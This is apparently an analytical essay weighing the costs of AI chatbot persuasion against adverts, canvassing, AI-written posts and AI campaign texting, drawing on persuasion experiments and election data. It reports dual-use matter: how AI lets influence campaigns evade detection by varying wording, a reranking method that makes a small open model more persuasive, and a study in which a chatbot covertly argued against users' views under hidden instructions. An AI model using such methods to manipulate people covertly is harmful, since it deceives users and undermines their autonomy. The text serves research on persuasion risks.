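Two other details affect the estimate for adverts, in opposite directions. The experts estimated how an advert's effect one day after viewing compares with its effect in the survey immediately afterwards, so their answers already allow for a day's decay. Applying those answers to an effect measured at five weeks counts some of the decay twice and makes adverts look worse than they should. However, the five-week figure for video comes from the three-minute film, and nobody in this research measured how long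 the effect of the 30-to-60-second adverts lasted. If it fades faster, adverts would cost more than the table indicates.

The $48–$74 range is a fair estimate of what it costs to change a survey answer among people who are willing to chat. It is weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertising, but a reader who sees the two ranges side by side in a news report would have no way of knowing that.

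### How many people each method could persuade

A low price per person is of limited use if the campaign soon runs out of people. Chen and colleagues estimated how far each method might scale, and the total costs below follow from their figures.

| Method | Audience | People persuaded | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, paid Meta recruits | 130 million adults see the advert and 1.1 million hold a conversation | 57,000 | about $4.2 million |
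| Chatbot, Prolific | All 110,000 active American users | 5,500 | about $260,000 |
| YouTube adverts for a month | 42 million viewers | 21,000 | about $2.1 million |

Prolific is the cheapest way to recruit people for a chatbot conversation, but it is also the first to run out of participants. Even if every active American user took part, the campaign would gain 5,500 supporters, spread across the whole country.

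The team concludes that advertising is much easier to scale, even though its estimate of the total number of people persuaded is higher for the Meta chatbot than for the YouTube advert. Per thousand people reached, the two are close, with 0.44 persuaded by the chatbot and 0.5 by the advert. But YouTube says it can reach its audience in a month, whereas the Meta total of 57,000 assumes that the response rate from a two-day trial would hold across half the adult population of the United States. The researchers call that total a possible upper bound, partly because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. The YouTube total also depends on the 1% assumption. At 14%, a month of adverts would persuade 294,000 people.

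The constraint is tighter in small elections. In *Why Voter Mobilization Matters*, Green and Gerber (2019) point out that fewer than 500 votes often decide primaries and municipal elections in the United States. At $48 to $74 each, 500 extra supporters would cost only $24,000 to $37,000, but gaining them would take 10,000 conversations. At the response rate of the paid Meta trial, the campaign would have to show its advert to about 1.1 million people, and few places where 500 votes settle an election have that many residents.

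### What human campaigns pay for a vote

Political scientists have calculated costs like these for human campaigners since the early 2000s, mostly for getting people to vote. Donald Green and Alan Gerber, then both at Yale, did much of the work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing Is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds* gives their calculation for canvassing. A canvasser earns $16 an hour and talks to 12 people in that time, and one extra person votes for every 14 conversations.

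*$16 ÷ 12 × 14 = $19 per extra vote*

On the same basis, leaflets cost $43 per extra vote, phone calls $35 to $200 and direct mail $59 to $200. Emails and automated calls had no detectable effect. The $19 figure also appears in Roll Call's *Want Higher Turnout?* (2004), which adds that the effect extends to other people in the household. In a radio interview for WNYC Studios' *The Mobilization Equation*, Green gave a typical range of $20 to $30 for a doorstep visit and said mail might cost three to five times as much.

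The cost per vote of phone calls varies so widely because it depends heavily on who is calling. Nickerson, in *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout*, studied eight non-partisan campaigns in which volunteers made brief, personal calls. The calls raised turnout by 3.8 percentage points at $26 per vote, which made them competitive with canvassing. Green and Gerber's earlier experiments with professional phone banks had found no such effect.

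The canvassers' $19 is the cost of a recorded vote, while the chatbot's $48 is the cost of a different answer to a survey question five weeks later, so the two figures don't show which is the better buy. A turnout campaign mostly talks to people it expects to agree with it already, and it tries to get them to the polls rather than change their minds. Researchers then check public records to see who voted. The conversations are also much shorter, since a doorstep reminder at 12 contacts an hour takes about five minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the British policy conversations.

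The old figures also overstate how effective human campaigners are. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reanalysed 240 American field experiments and found that effects were between 33% and 76% smaller in even-year general elections, when seats in Congress are at stake, than in other elections. Researchers prefer to run experiments in quiet local elections because effects are easier to detect there. People who still haven't decided to vote in a presidential year are harder to persuade, and other campaigns have probably contacted them already.

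| Tactic | Published cost per extra vote | Turnout gain in smaller elections | Turnout gain in major elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | $19–$30 | 4.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Volunteer phone calls | $26 | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Professional phone calls | up to $200 | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Ordinary direct mail | $59–$200 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

With a gain of 3.1 points, each extra vote takes about 33 doorstep conversations instead of 14. At the wages used in the original calculation, that raises the cost per vote from $19 to about $44, and wages have risen since 2004.

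The gains for canvassing and live calls apply only to people the campaign spoke to, whereas the gains for mail apply to everyone on the mailing list. Mann and Haenschen calculate that a canvass needs a very high, perhaps unrealistic, contact rate to beat text messages or mail that uses social pressure. Much of the evidence is old, and people have become less willing to answer the door or the phone. Human campaigners therefore also have trouble getting people to talk, though less than the chatbot did on Meta, where fewer than one person in a hundred took up the conversation.

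Published estimates of the cost of persuasion are much scarcer, because researchers often find no persuasive effect in the contests they have studied most. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 40 experiments and ran nine more, and the average effect on candidate choice was zero in both sets. When the treatment effect is zero, the formula cannot produce a cost per persuaded voter, since no amount of spending would persuade one.

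Kalla and Broockman found two rare exceptions. One arises when campaigns contact voters long before election day and researchers measure the effect immediately, but that effect decays. The other arises when a candidate takes unusually unpopular positions and a campaign invests heavily in identifying persuadable voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes a Senate race in which this kind of targeting produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. A canvass that effective would match the chatbot's $48–$74 if each conversation cost between about $4.50 and $6.90, including the cost of working out whom to talk to. It would also be winning votes for a candidate, which is harder than changing a view on tuition.

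Kalla also worked on the chatbot estimates, and the team assumed such a small effect for adverts partly because he and Broockman had found effects near zero. The same caution would apply to a chatbot that tried to change how people vote for president. Voters are easier to persuade on policy questions, where they can't always fall back on a party label, so the five-point effect on a tuition question shouldn't be carried over to a general election.

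Green and Gerber conclude from their research on turnout that more personal contact raises turnout more but is harder to repeat on a large scale. AI dialogue weakens that trade-off but doesn't remove it, because a canvasser's wage pays for walking up to people's doors as well as talking to them. A chatbot behind an advert reaches only the people who choose to respond.

### Bringing the estimate up to date

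No one seems to have published a newer estimate of the cost per person persuaded through AI dialogue, even though the models have changed a great deal since early 2025. Newer experiments allow a partial update of the earlier estimate.

The treatment effect has barely changed on the questions that can be compared. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, four later models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the second experiment of 2025. On the minimum wage, their average effect was 13.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The samples and instructions differed, so this isn't a clean test of progress, and the best model in the 2026 study did somewhat better than the average. Still, none of these differences is large enough to halve the cost per persuaded person.

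The cost depends more on how long the effect has to last. Using the rounded 13 points measured straight after the conversation, a chatbot costs $18 to $28 per persuaded person. Using the five-week effect gives the published $48 to $74. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders kept about 14% of their initial effect five to ten months later. If the same share of the 13 points survived, about 1.8 points would be left and the cost would rise to roughly $130 to $200. This last estimate is rough because the decay rate comes from other models, British issues and a different scale. Since each conversation costs the same whenever it happens, a campaign that talks to people the day before a vote persuades several times as many people per dollar as one that talks to them months earlier.

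The acquisition cost most needs updating, and it rests on two small advertising trials from early 2025. Many more people use chatbots now, and some of them may be readier to start talking to one. If the share of clickers who typed something had doubled since the unpaid trial, with everything else unchanged, the price would fall from $74 to about $37, while making the model's replies free would lower it by $1.

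## Is dialogue a greater new risk than better one-shot text?

The published costs put a chatbot and an advert fairly close together, and adverts are far easier to buy in bulk. The case for worrying more about AI conversation than about AI-written posts and leaflets therefore can't rest on price alone. It has four premises:

1. One-shot text was already cheap to copy, so AI saves a persuader little there.
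2. Better models improve single messages only slowly.
3. Dialogue persuades more than a fixed message.
4. Dialogue was scarce because it took human labour, and AI has removed that limit.

If all four hold, AI has changed dialogue more than it has changed text. That alone would not show that dialogue is the greater risk, because a persuader also needs an audience.

### What AI saves on posts

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated what propagandists paid for text before chatbots were common. It used job adverts and press reports about Russian operations, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts per hour. Dividing wages by output across those ranges gives an average of 44 cents per post. A language model could write a 40-token post for about a cent.

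AI saves 43 of the 44 cents it costs to have a person write a post, but this doesn't contradict the first premise, which is about copying. A finished post costs nothing to show to another reader. If 100 people read a 44-cent post, the writing costs less than half a cent per reader, and AI can't save more than that. At the same wages, a 14-minute conversation would cost between 33 cents and $2.22 and reach only one person.

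In 2023 Musser expected most propagandists to have a person check each post before it went out. AI then pays for itself when

*(wage ÷ (a × posts per hour) + inference cost) ÷ p < wage ÷ posts per hour*

Here *a* is how many times faster a worker can check a post than write one, and *p* is the share of the model's posts that are usable. Inference costs so little that the condition for saving money reduces to *a* > 1/*p*. If workers check posts four times as fast as they write them, using the model saves money when more than a quarter of its posts are usable. At that speed, with three quarters of the posts usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or two thirds of its writing costs.

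That is a substantial sum, but propagandists weren't short of posts before AI. Musser estimates from the size of the data files Twitter released that ten countries were each linked to at least 2 million inauthentic tweets by the end of 2021, with about 17 million each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia. Some of these campaigns used much cruder automation, such as accounts that posted verses of the Quran. Running a large network of fake accounts also often costs more than writing its posts, and better text generation doesn't reduce that running cost.

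AI helps influence campaigns avoid detection. Investigators often catch these campaigns because many accounts paste the same text or make the same foreign-language mistakes, but a model can word every post differently and write it fluently. The first premise is right about the cost of reaching one more reader, but it understates how much AI helps a campaign that needs its posts to look like the work of many different people.

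### What a bigger model adds to a single message

The main evidence for the second premise is *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), describes the experiment in detail. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their view on one of ten policies. Most first read a message of roughly 150 to 250 words, written by one of 24 language models or by the researchers, while a control group read no message.

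A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that researchers use to measure a model's size:

*gain in points = 1.26 × ln(how many times bigger the model is)*

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and making it ten times bigger adds about 2.9. These figures may overstate the gain for the largest models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model that was probably more than 40 times smaller. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the messages the researchers wrote themselves.

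To find out why model size helped at all, the team scored the messages for length, readability, moral and emotional language, and task completion. Only task completion, meaning that the model wrote coherent text, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side, reliably predicted persuasion. After the team adjusted for it, size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already had perfect task completion scores, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on it.

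So the second premise is well supported, at least for model size. But it only helps the argument if conversation improves faster than single messages, and it doesn't seem to as models grow. In their 2025 *Science* study of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much training computation added 1.6 points. If a developer expands a model and its training data in step, that increase makes the model about three times bigger, which would add about 1.5 points by the formula for single messages.

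Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, seems to increase persuasion in conversation more than added computation does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. They didn't run the same test on fixed messages, so better post-training might improve those just as much.

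### Conversation against a fixed text

The same *Science* study provides the best evidence for the third premise. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political positions. They report 76,977 participants in their accepted manuscript, while Simon puts the number at more than 42,000. The figures may differ because some people took part more than once.

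In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved it by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The paper reports the gains from conversation as 41% and 52%. The first percentage doesn't match the baseline, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but either way conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as the text.

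Not every experiment has found dialogue more persuasive than one-shot text. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial American issues and found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their result contrasts sharply with recent smaller studies. Their study deserves more weight because it was very large and found dialogue more persuasive with two different models, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat 1.5 as a constant.

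### Conversation against campaign adverts

A 200-word text is a weak comparison for dialogue, since campaigns spend their money on video. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) compared chatbots with political adverts during real elections. In the American experiment, described by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved candidate preference by two to three points on a 0–100 scale. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the results were even more striking among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

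The most quoted figure is the 3.9 points by which the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters. AEI describes this as roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The experiment didn't show anyone an advert, so the advert figure comes from other people in other years. The 3.9 points is also the effect on voters who started on the opposite side and had the most room to move. Using the overall effect of two to three points would make the ratio smaller.

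In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee wanted the claim toned down, arguing that the effects are similar to those of earlier human messages after a correction for multiple comparisons. That correction affects how confident readers should be that an effect exists, but it doesn't change the effect's estimated size, so it isn't a good reason to shrink the estimate. The difference in participants and settings is a better reason, and Chen and colleagues make that criticism in their March 2026 study.

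One study directly compared dialogue with a one-shot message, but less fully than its abstract suggests. In August 2025, participants in its tuition experiment either watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or talked to one of four models. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points. Every model did better, from Grok 4 at 18.8 points to Claude Sonnet 4 at 22.4.

The team planned a second direct test, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed a blank page to participants who were meant to see the advert. The team instead used the advert's effect from its 2025 study and reweighted it to match the new participants, which reduced the estimate from 9.7 points to 5.9. A further experiment in November 2025 tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not include an advert.

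| Test | Conversation | Fixed message | Same experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and a 200-word text | 9.0 | 6.1 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 and a 200-word text | 10.5 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Pro-Harris chatbot and past adverts, likely Trump voters | 3.9 | about 1 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an advert, tuition | 20.3 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an advert, minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an advert, restrooms | 6.0 | 9.8 | Yes |
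| Four models from 2025 and an advert, tuition | 20.3 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Four models from 2025 and an advert, minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 | No |

The first three rows give average shifts on a 0–100 scale and the rest give changes in the share of people who agree, so the numbers are only comparable within a row.

On tuition, the chatbots' effect was the same in both studies, but the advert's effect fell from 19.1 points in the 2025 study to 13.5 in the later one. A different mix of participants, a different video or chance could explain the fall, but better chatbots can't. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness, and the later study is often taken to overturn the 2025 finding that chatbots and adverts were about equally persuasive.

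The later study also dropped the question about transgender people's use of restrooms, the only issue on which the advert had clearly done better, and it measured opinion only immediately after the conversation. So I think it weakens the case for parity but does not overturn it.

 

The fair reading is that chatbots now beat one advert on one policy in a direct test, immediately after the conversation.

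### Why propagandists posted instead of talking

The fourth premise is about labour, and one of Musser's sources illustrates the economics of using human workers. In 2022 a Russian reporter interviewed for a job at Cyber Front Z, a propaganda outfit that expected its staff to write 200 comments a shift. In eight hours without a break, a worker could have held about 34 conversations of 14 minutes each. Each conversation would reach only one person, so an employer who wanted reach would choose the comments, which any number of people might see.

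How much AI saves depends on whose labour it replaces. A conversation with a frontier model costs about a twentieth as much as one with a British worker paid £12 an hour. But at Cyber Front Z's lowest wage, a conversation cost 33 cents, only about twice the price of one with a frontier model. For that employer, the bigger gain may be in quality, since the model writes fluent, well-informed English. A small model would also cut the price of a conversation to a fraction of a cent.

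A persuader may not need a commercial chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, draft 12 replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Copying the method would take some work, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations. Still, anyone with moderate technical skill can now run persuasive conversations without hiring people to hold them, though finding people to talk to still takes labour.

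### Could a longer text do the same job?

A conversation gives people more to read than a 200-word message does, so its persuasive advantage may have little to do with dialogue. The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their pace. The chatbots that tied with adverts in 2025 wrote about 260 to 280 words per conversation, while those that beat an advert later that year wrote about 610. A campaign could put the same facts in an article without having to answer replies.

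In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions to the models and found that each extra factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, GPT-4o's conversations would have needed roughly ten more claims than its 200-word message to account for the 2.9-point gap. The average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims in total. GPT-4o may have made more than the average, but the number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

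Other results cast doubt on the information account. Chen and colleagues gave some chatbots the instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 points to 20.3, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0, and there was no overall benefit. The team also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship, and rebutting the person had the strongest negative one. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well suggest action when somebody already agrees with it and argue when they don't.

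The alternative explanation, that dialogue works because it adapts to the listener, isn't much better supported. In the *Science* study, telling the model about the person's views and background added only 0.4 points. Instructions based on deep canvassing, a technique built around listening and shared experience, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

A better test, which none of these studies ran, would give one group the conversation and another a fixed text with the same claims, such as the AI's side of somebody else's chat. If the fixed text were equally persuasive, the third premise would fail in its strict form, although dialogue might still matter because it gets people to read so much. Few people would finish a 1,700-word leaflet about public policy, but they may be more willing to read another 300 words that answer something they have just typed.

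### Adverts don't need permission

A chatbot needs the person to reply, whereas a campaign can show an unskippable advert to someone who would never have chosen to watch it. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside experiments, exposure to a persuasive chatbot is often voluntary and conscious, and people can avoid it. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because people may be least willing to sit through the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best.

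A persuader could avoid the problem by hiding the argument inside ordinary chatbot use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that this loses most of the persuasive effect. A single open conversation in a survey moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion.

Defenders of the dialogue argument can reply that people can ignore an advert they are forced to see. That is why the experts surveyed in 2025 expected a YouTube advert to have only about 14% of the effect it has in a survey. They have a point, but in making it they concede that dialogue's advantage applies only to people who agree to talk.

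### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Tappin's argument that exposure matters more than persuasiveness is harder to answer. On the best evidence, dialogue has about 1.5 times the effect of a fixed message on each person. A fixed message can make up for that by reaching 50% more people, and popular posts reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as ordinary ones.

The same arithmetic applies to cost. If an advert and a chatbot have equal effects in a survey, the advert is cheaper per person persuaded as long as it keeps at least about 1.4% to 2.1% of its effect. If the chatbot is 1.5 times as persuasive, the advert has to keep about 2% to 3%. That is still far below the experts' median of 14%, so the newer evidence for dialogue hardly changes the comparison.

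*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on people's attitudes and its effects on their actions. The choice of persuasion strategy also seemed to matter less for actions than for attitudes, so the researchers suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people exposed or engaged at all. If so, we can't predict much about how many people will act from an extra three points on an attitude scale.

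However, the objection is about what produces the most influence, while the four premises are about what AI has changed. Even if exposure is a persuader's most valuable asset, AI hasn't made it easier to get. A model can write a million posts, but who sees them still depends on follower counts, advertising budgets and recommendation algorithms, as it did before language models existed.

### Flooding the feed

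That reply is weakest where posting more messages reaches more people. A campaign can't know in advance which post will spread, but it can write more of them. If one post in 10,000 spreads widely, a campaign that writes 10,000 can expect one to do so. At frontier-model output prices, 10,000 messages of 200 words cost a little over $100. One conversation costs as much as about sixteen of these messages, which would need only two attentive readers in total to match its effect.

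Nai and Vargiu, who were also referees for the *Nature* article, suggested in their review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that the worst effects of language models may come from misleading content flooding public space, not from one-on-one conversations. Chen and colleagues likewise say that flooding social media could have similar effects on a potentially much larger scale. None of the experiments described here, including theirs, tested this.

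A campaign that publishes 10,000 posts may not get 10,000 fair chances of success. It needs accounts that people follow and that platforms don't remove, and Musser thought these often cost more than the writing. Its posts also compete with one another, and with everyone else's AI-written posts, for people's limited attention. Each post's chance of success should therefore fall as the volume rises, though nobody knows how fast.

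Flooding can also do harm without persuading anyone. Musser notes that for a campaign meant only to distract people, the quality of individual posts may not matter. An experiment that measures changes of opinion would miss that harm, so evidence that conversation persuades better can't show that flooding is less dangerous.

### The claim that survives

The evidence doesn't support the broad claim that AI dialogue is a greater risk than AI-written text. Supporting that claim would require knowing how many people each can reach, and flooding in particular hasn't been tested.

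AI has changed dialogue more than it has changed text, at least among people who are already willing to talk. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 such people. A conversation with GPT-4o would move their average opinion about three points further than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. By the formula for single messages, the organisation would need a model ten times bigger to get a similar gain from text. Paying people £12 an hour to hold the conversations would cost about £2,800, while even a frontier model would cost about $170.

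This version of the argument doesn't depend on the second premise, since increasing model size improves conversation about as slowly as it improves text. It also doesn't depend on why dialogue works. If dialogue's advantage comes mostly from its length, the organisation could send its 1,000 people a long article instead, but it would have to get them to read it.

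## Can cheap conversations reach people who did not ask for them?

In the Meta and Prolific trials, researchers invited people to chat and paid to recruit each one. A persuader has two other ways to get an audience. A campaign can contact people directly, as some American campaigns did by text message in 2026, or a company that runs a popular chatbot can insert arguments into conversations its users start for other reasons. Texting can reach almost anyone whose number is on file, but each attempt costs money and few people reply. The chatbot company spends almost nothing to reach its existing users, but they seldom talk about politics.

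### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns tried using AI to text voters before the November elections. Ace Parsi's campaign for Congress in West Virginia did so even though Parsi, a Democrat, called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people didn't support. The systems are language models given campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

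The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a person still writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI replies when somebody answers (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos, which sells an AI texting service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* contrasts this with the usual campaign text, a block of information followed by a link.

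It is hard to tell how many campaigns have used these systems. Convos worked with 10 in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of 100 by July 2026, but vendors told Javaid that their clients were reluctant to say publicly that they used the systems.

### Replies and conversations

The clearest count comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. That happens to match the response rate in Chen and colleagues' paid Meta trial, even though an advert is easier to ignore than a text sent to someone's own phone.

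Vector Political, another vendor, gives much higher figures. Marty Santalucia, a partner in the firm, told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Santalucia also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1%. The two statements are compatible if a "conversation" means an exchange of ten or more texts, because Santalucia's percentages imply 12,500 to 50,000 of those from 2.5 million texts to different people. Another possible explanation is that the firm texted the same people several times.

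The trade news site CMOtech reports another vendor's results, which have a similar problem. Nearly 71,000 texts drew a 2% response, or about 1,420 people, and almost 14% of those who "engaged" became donors, making 115 contributions. If everyone who responded had engaged, there would have been about 200 donors. But 115 is 14% of only about 820, so roughly four in ten of those who responded weren't counted as engaged.

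A reply rate overstates how many people have a conversation, since a reply can be a single word asking the sender to stop. All these numbers also come from firms that sell the service or from a group that bought it. None of them was compared with a control group, so they don't show whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

### From a million texts to a few hundred people

To estimate what a million texts might achieve, a campaign can extend the earlier formula by one step:

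*people persuaded = texts × reply rate × share of repliers who stay × effect per conversation*

With Wisconsin's reply rate, Vector's 10–20% for the share who stay and the five-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the result is

*1,000,000 × 0.009 × (0.10 to 0.20) × 0.05 = 45 to 90 people*

An exchange of ten texts is a reasonable match for the survey conversations, in which the median participant took four turns. The table repeats the calculation with Vector's figures. It assumes an illustrative price of three cents per text. If a campaign paid one cent, the figures in the last column would be a third as large.

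| Figures used | Replies | Long exchanges | People persuaded | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin reply rate | 9,000 | 900–1,800 | 45–90 | $330–$670 |
| Vector's percentages | 50,000–100,000 | 5,000–20,000 | 250–1,000 | $30–$120 |
| Vector's totals, counting each conversation as long | not given | 8,000–12,000 | 400–600 | $50–$75 |

The costs leave out the model's replies, which would add at most $3,400 to a $30,000 texting bill.

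If Vector's figures are typical, AI texting costs about the same per persuaded person as the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' study, which recruited people through Meta. If Wisconsin's are typical, it costs several times as much. Both estimates are probably too low, because campaigns mostly text people about candidates, not tuition policy.

Ordinary texts are a surprisingly strong baseline. Northeastern University's *political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes research in which texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms. That is 2,500 extra voters per million people, more than any row of the table gives, and it took no dialogue. Getting a supporter to vote isn't the same as changing an opponent's mind, but a campaign that knows who its supporters are would probably do better by texting them reminders to vote.

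Those texts may not work as well now. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. One voter in Cleveland was getting up to five messages a day and couldn't tell who had sent them. A language model can give that voter a better answer only if she replies to a text first.

### What the law adds to the cost

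Phone calls would be an obvious next step, since a 14-minute conversation with a voice model costs at most 70 cents. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites a Republican operative who said that AI agents that phone voters and try to persuade them were coming. The law is a bigger obstacle than the price. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received robocalls in an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission then applied its existing rules on artificial voices to AI-generated calls, so the caller generally needs the person's consent in advance. Wisconsin Public Radio, which says the robocalls led to this decision, describes it as making AI-generated voice calls illegal. A campaign that wants a voice model to call everyone on the voter file therefore has to collect their consent first, which adds to its acquisition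 costs.

The rules for texts are looser but still affect the price. *Political Text Messaging*, a guide from the texting vendor Call Loop, says that mobile carriers require campaigns to register. It advises campaigns to contact people on the voter file through peer-to-peer texting, in which a person sends each message. This may be why a human usually sends the first text in an AI exchange. If a worker paid $16 an hour can send 1,000 texts an hour, wages add 1.6 cents to each one, even when AI handles the rest of the conversation.

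Campaigns also have to stop texting people who ask them to. NJBIZ's *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not* points out that many campaigns send from several numbers, so a voter who opts out with one may keep hearing from another. If a campaign honors opt-outs across all its numbers, its contact list shrinks as it sends texts. In the example from CMOtech, fewer than 1% opted out, but only 2% responded, so the sender could have lost nearly one contact for every two responses.

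California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is dealing with a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon require disclosure too. Disclosure probably does little to reduce persuasion once a conversation has begun, because Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was no more persuasive when it pretended to be human. It might still discourage people from replying. The Wisconsin texts identified the sender as a virtual assistant, but no version hid this, so we can't tell whether disclosure reduced replies.

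### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

A company that runs a chatbot doesn't have to text people to reach them, but it lacks an occasion to bring up politics. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in late September 2026. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or about 25 in every 250,000 conversations.

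In April and May, politics also accounted for only about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude, level with home furnishing, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*. The category was "politics and public record", so its closeness to Anthropic's 0.51% is partly coincidence. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, politics' share of conversations rose by about a fifth relative to states that voted later.

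A small share of conversations can include a larger share of users. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If election conversations were spread evenly, the chance of having at least one would be

*1 − (1 − 0.0051)^80 = 34%*

Some people talk about politics often and many never do, so the true figure should be lower. People who raise it are also likely to be politically engaged and therefore harder to persuade.

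The September figure does not reflect Election Day, though. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude that day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, around ten times the earlier share. Free Systems had projected about 0.7% for the autumn, but it defined its category differently.

Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. But in judicial races and on ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters may know very little about these contests, so they have less reason to reject what they read, and an effect on Election Day only has to last until the person votes. Openings for persuasion are rare on average, but they may be most common when they would be most useful to a persuader.

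### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

None of this shows what would happen if a chatbot used its opportunities to persuade. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested that in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, then emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the researchers paid participants.

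Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to get familiar with it before any persuasion began. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody. Another 1,106 had the ordinary chatbot, as did the remaining 632, who also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey at the end. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

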